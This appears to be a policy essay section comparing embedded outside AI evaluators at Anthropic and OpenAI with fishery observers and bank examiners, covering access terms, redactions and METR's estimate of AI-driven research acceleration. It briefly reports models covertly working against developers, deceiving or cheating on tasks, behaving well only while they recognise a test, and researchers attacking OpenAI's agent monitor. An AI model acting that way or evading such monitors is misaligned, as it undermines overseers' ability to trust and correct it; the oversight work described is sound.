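| Moves with the harm | Poorly | With some kinds of misuse, but not with the pace of research | Closely, if the harm comes from AI speeding up AI research |

An auditor can check a release date from anywhere. But to enforce a lag, the auditor would have to compare the models running on the company's chips with the hashes on file, and find out what employees were using those models for.

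## Observers inside AI companies

The best evidence of which models a company's researchers use is inside the company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. These evaluators assess safety and have no quota to enforce, but they are the nearest AI equivalent to an observer on a trawler.

### METR at Anthropic

By mid-October, Anthropic had started to give a team from METR "employee-like" access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that they can use internal systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's risk team. METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can't veto a report but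 can require METR to remove some confidential information.

Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its largest assessment at Anthropic, though the company provided free use of its models.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access too. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. The programme looks much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to.

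| Assessor | What it examines | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, with six staff for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | An assessment of that run, possibly followed by one of OpenAI's monitoring |
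| Transluce, a non-profit research lab, for six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to help OpenAI monitor and correct them | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce takes no payment, while OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce can say publicly what access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected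 its conclusions.

Transluce's staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the staff can't publish the results for internal models, even if they find that one is deceiving its users.

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was already saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

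Even so, assessors have more say over how their findings are reported than they did in 2025. That year, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it covered outside testers' findings in its own reports on new models "where possible and relevant" (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025)). Apollo and Transluce will now write their own reports.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

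The most informative example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they saw employee surveys and results for unreleased models.

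In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

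METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, a share that Tadepalli disputes. On a simple reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2.

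Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and an outside scientist might have read it differently.

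Redactions had caused less trouble in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside those companies, and METR wrote that, apart from the redactions it had noted, the report omitted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, because a company can discuss a misbehaving agent without revealing how it trains models, while evidence of why its research has sped up would reveal many of its trade secrets. A regulator limiting the pace of research would need that evidence.

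Inside access revealed something the public couldn't have learned otherwise. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but "about two" would have told readers more.

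METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed even though they had seen much of the same private evidence.

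### Compared with observers on fishing boats

Alaska's full-coverage fishing boats carry an observer on every trip, whereas at OpenAI, METR's first assessment covers one training run and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. British Columbia's reviewers watch only a tenth of the fishing, but they choose which tenth at random afterwards, so skippers have to log every haul honestly. An AI company that agrees on the scope of a review in advance knows which work won't be checked.

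AI assessors are fairly independent financially. METR and Transluce refuse fees for this work, whereas Alaskan vessel owners with full coverage pay for their own observers. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need companies' fees, though it does need their cooperation to see unreleased models. Goodfire's independence is less clear, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, according to the report that Mowshowitz cites, but he thinks its assessment resembles contract work.

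Observers on Alaska's groundfish boats must report violations to the government. Under its published terms, Transluce sends its full findings to OpenAI's board committee, and the terms name no government agency. Under a quota, assessors would have to be required to report any breach to the regulator and allowed to hand over evidence that the company wanted redacted.

Fishing crews have harassed and threatened observers, and American law makes it an offence to interfere with one. An AI assessor is more likely to fear losing access. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a deeper assessment, but the details aren't settled, which gives it a reason to avoid a quarrel. Its rights to publicise refusals and to take disputes to the board committee help protect it from this pressure. A regulator could remove most of the pressure by assigning assessors to companies and deciding what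 they can see.

Reports from fishery observers in Alaska can lead to penalties, though only 7% of the cases they reported in recent years did. Findings by METR or Apollo don't automatically lead to a fine, but their reports could help prosecutors bring a case under another law. In California, for example, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million.

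Observers inside AI companies cannot measure output as reliably as fishery observers can. A fishery observer can identify a cod and weigh it, and another observer would get nearly the same weight. METR had to decide which benchmarks, dates and companies to compare, and its answer could have been 1.1 or 2.9 depending on those choices. The assessors also had to judge how closely well-specified tests reflect ordinary research, which has no agreed unit of measurement.

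Unlike a barrel of oil or a landed fish, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well only until the test is over. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. Apollo therefore wants evidence from training and everyday internal use as well as from tests. If it finds no attempt to undermine safeguards, the model may have hidden one, so Apollo also has to judge whether the model's written reasoning would have revealed it.

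In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing hypotheses about risk and publishing as much evidence as they can. Outsiders could then tell a tough, competent evaluator from a friendly one. METR's November assessment, which came six weeks after her article, fell well short of that standard, though not by METR's choice.

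### The White House deadlines

Six companies signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
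| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a date carries no penalty. A company has to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the audit has no deadline. The list doesn't specify what the auditor may see or publish. The minimum standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different set. Nothing on the list limits compute, capability or the speed of research.

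The auditor deadline may change very little for some companies. OpenAI already presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The deadline could matter more for companies that have no outside assessor yet.

### Bank examiners and the need for a number

Anthropic compares METR's team to the government examiners who work inside large banks. This is a better comparison than fishing in one respect, because examiners are supposed to use judgement. American examiners rate a bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market changes, and no formula can measure whether management is competent. Regulators can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase that Congress left undefined, and can fine or remove executives.

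AI assessors can find faults of this kind without measuring capability. In 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. Assessors can see that a monitor missed an attack without a capability index, and a regulator with the right powers could order the company to fix the monitor and send the assessors back to check.

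But bank regulators don't rely on judgement alone. If a bank's tangible equity, roughly its own money after subtracting intangible assets, falls to 2% of total assets, American regulators must normally put it into receivership within 90 days, even if they would prefer to wait. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the weakness of both methods. Examiners had 31 open findings against the bank, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to make it fix its problems. Its reported capital looked adequate because the rules let it leave out large losses on bonds it hadn't sold.

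An examiner's judgement is also a poor basis for a quota. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and the lower end of the confidence interval was about a fifth below that. If a law set the limit at twice the earlier rate, an estimate with the same relative error would have to reach about 2.5 before the whole interval lay above the limit. A company could therefore exceed the limit by about a quarter without a regulator being able to prove it, whereas the tolerance band for the oil lease was only 4%. Anthropic's lawyers could also argue for the analysis that gave 1.1, and METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence in reply.

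Assessors would be more useful for enforcing a quota if it limited something they could count, such as research compute. With employee-like access, they could question the researchers behind a project the company had classed as safety work, which an auditor with only the logs can't do. But Anthropic considers compute figures too commercially sensitive to publish, so the assessors would need a legal right to give the regulator the full figures.
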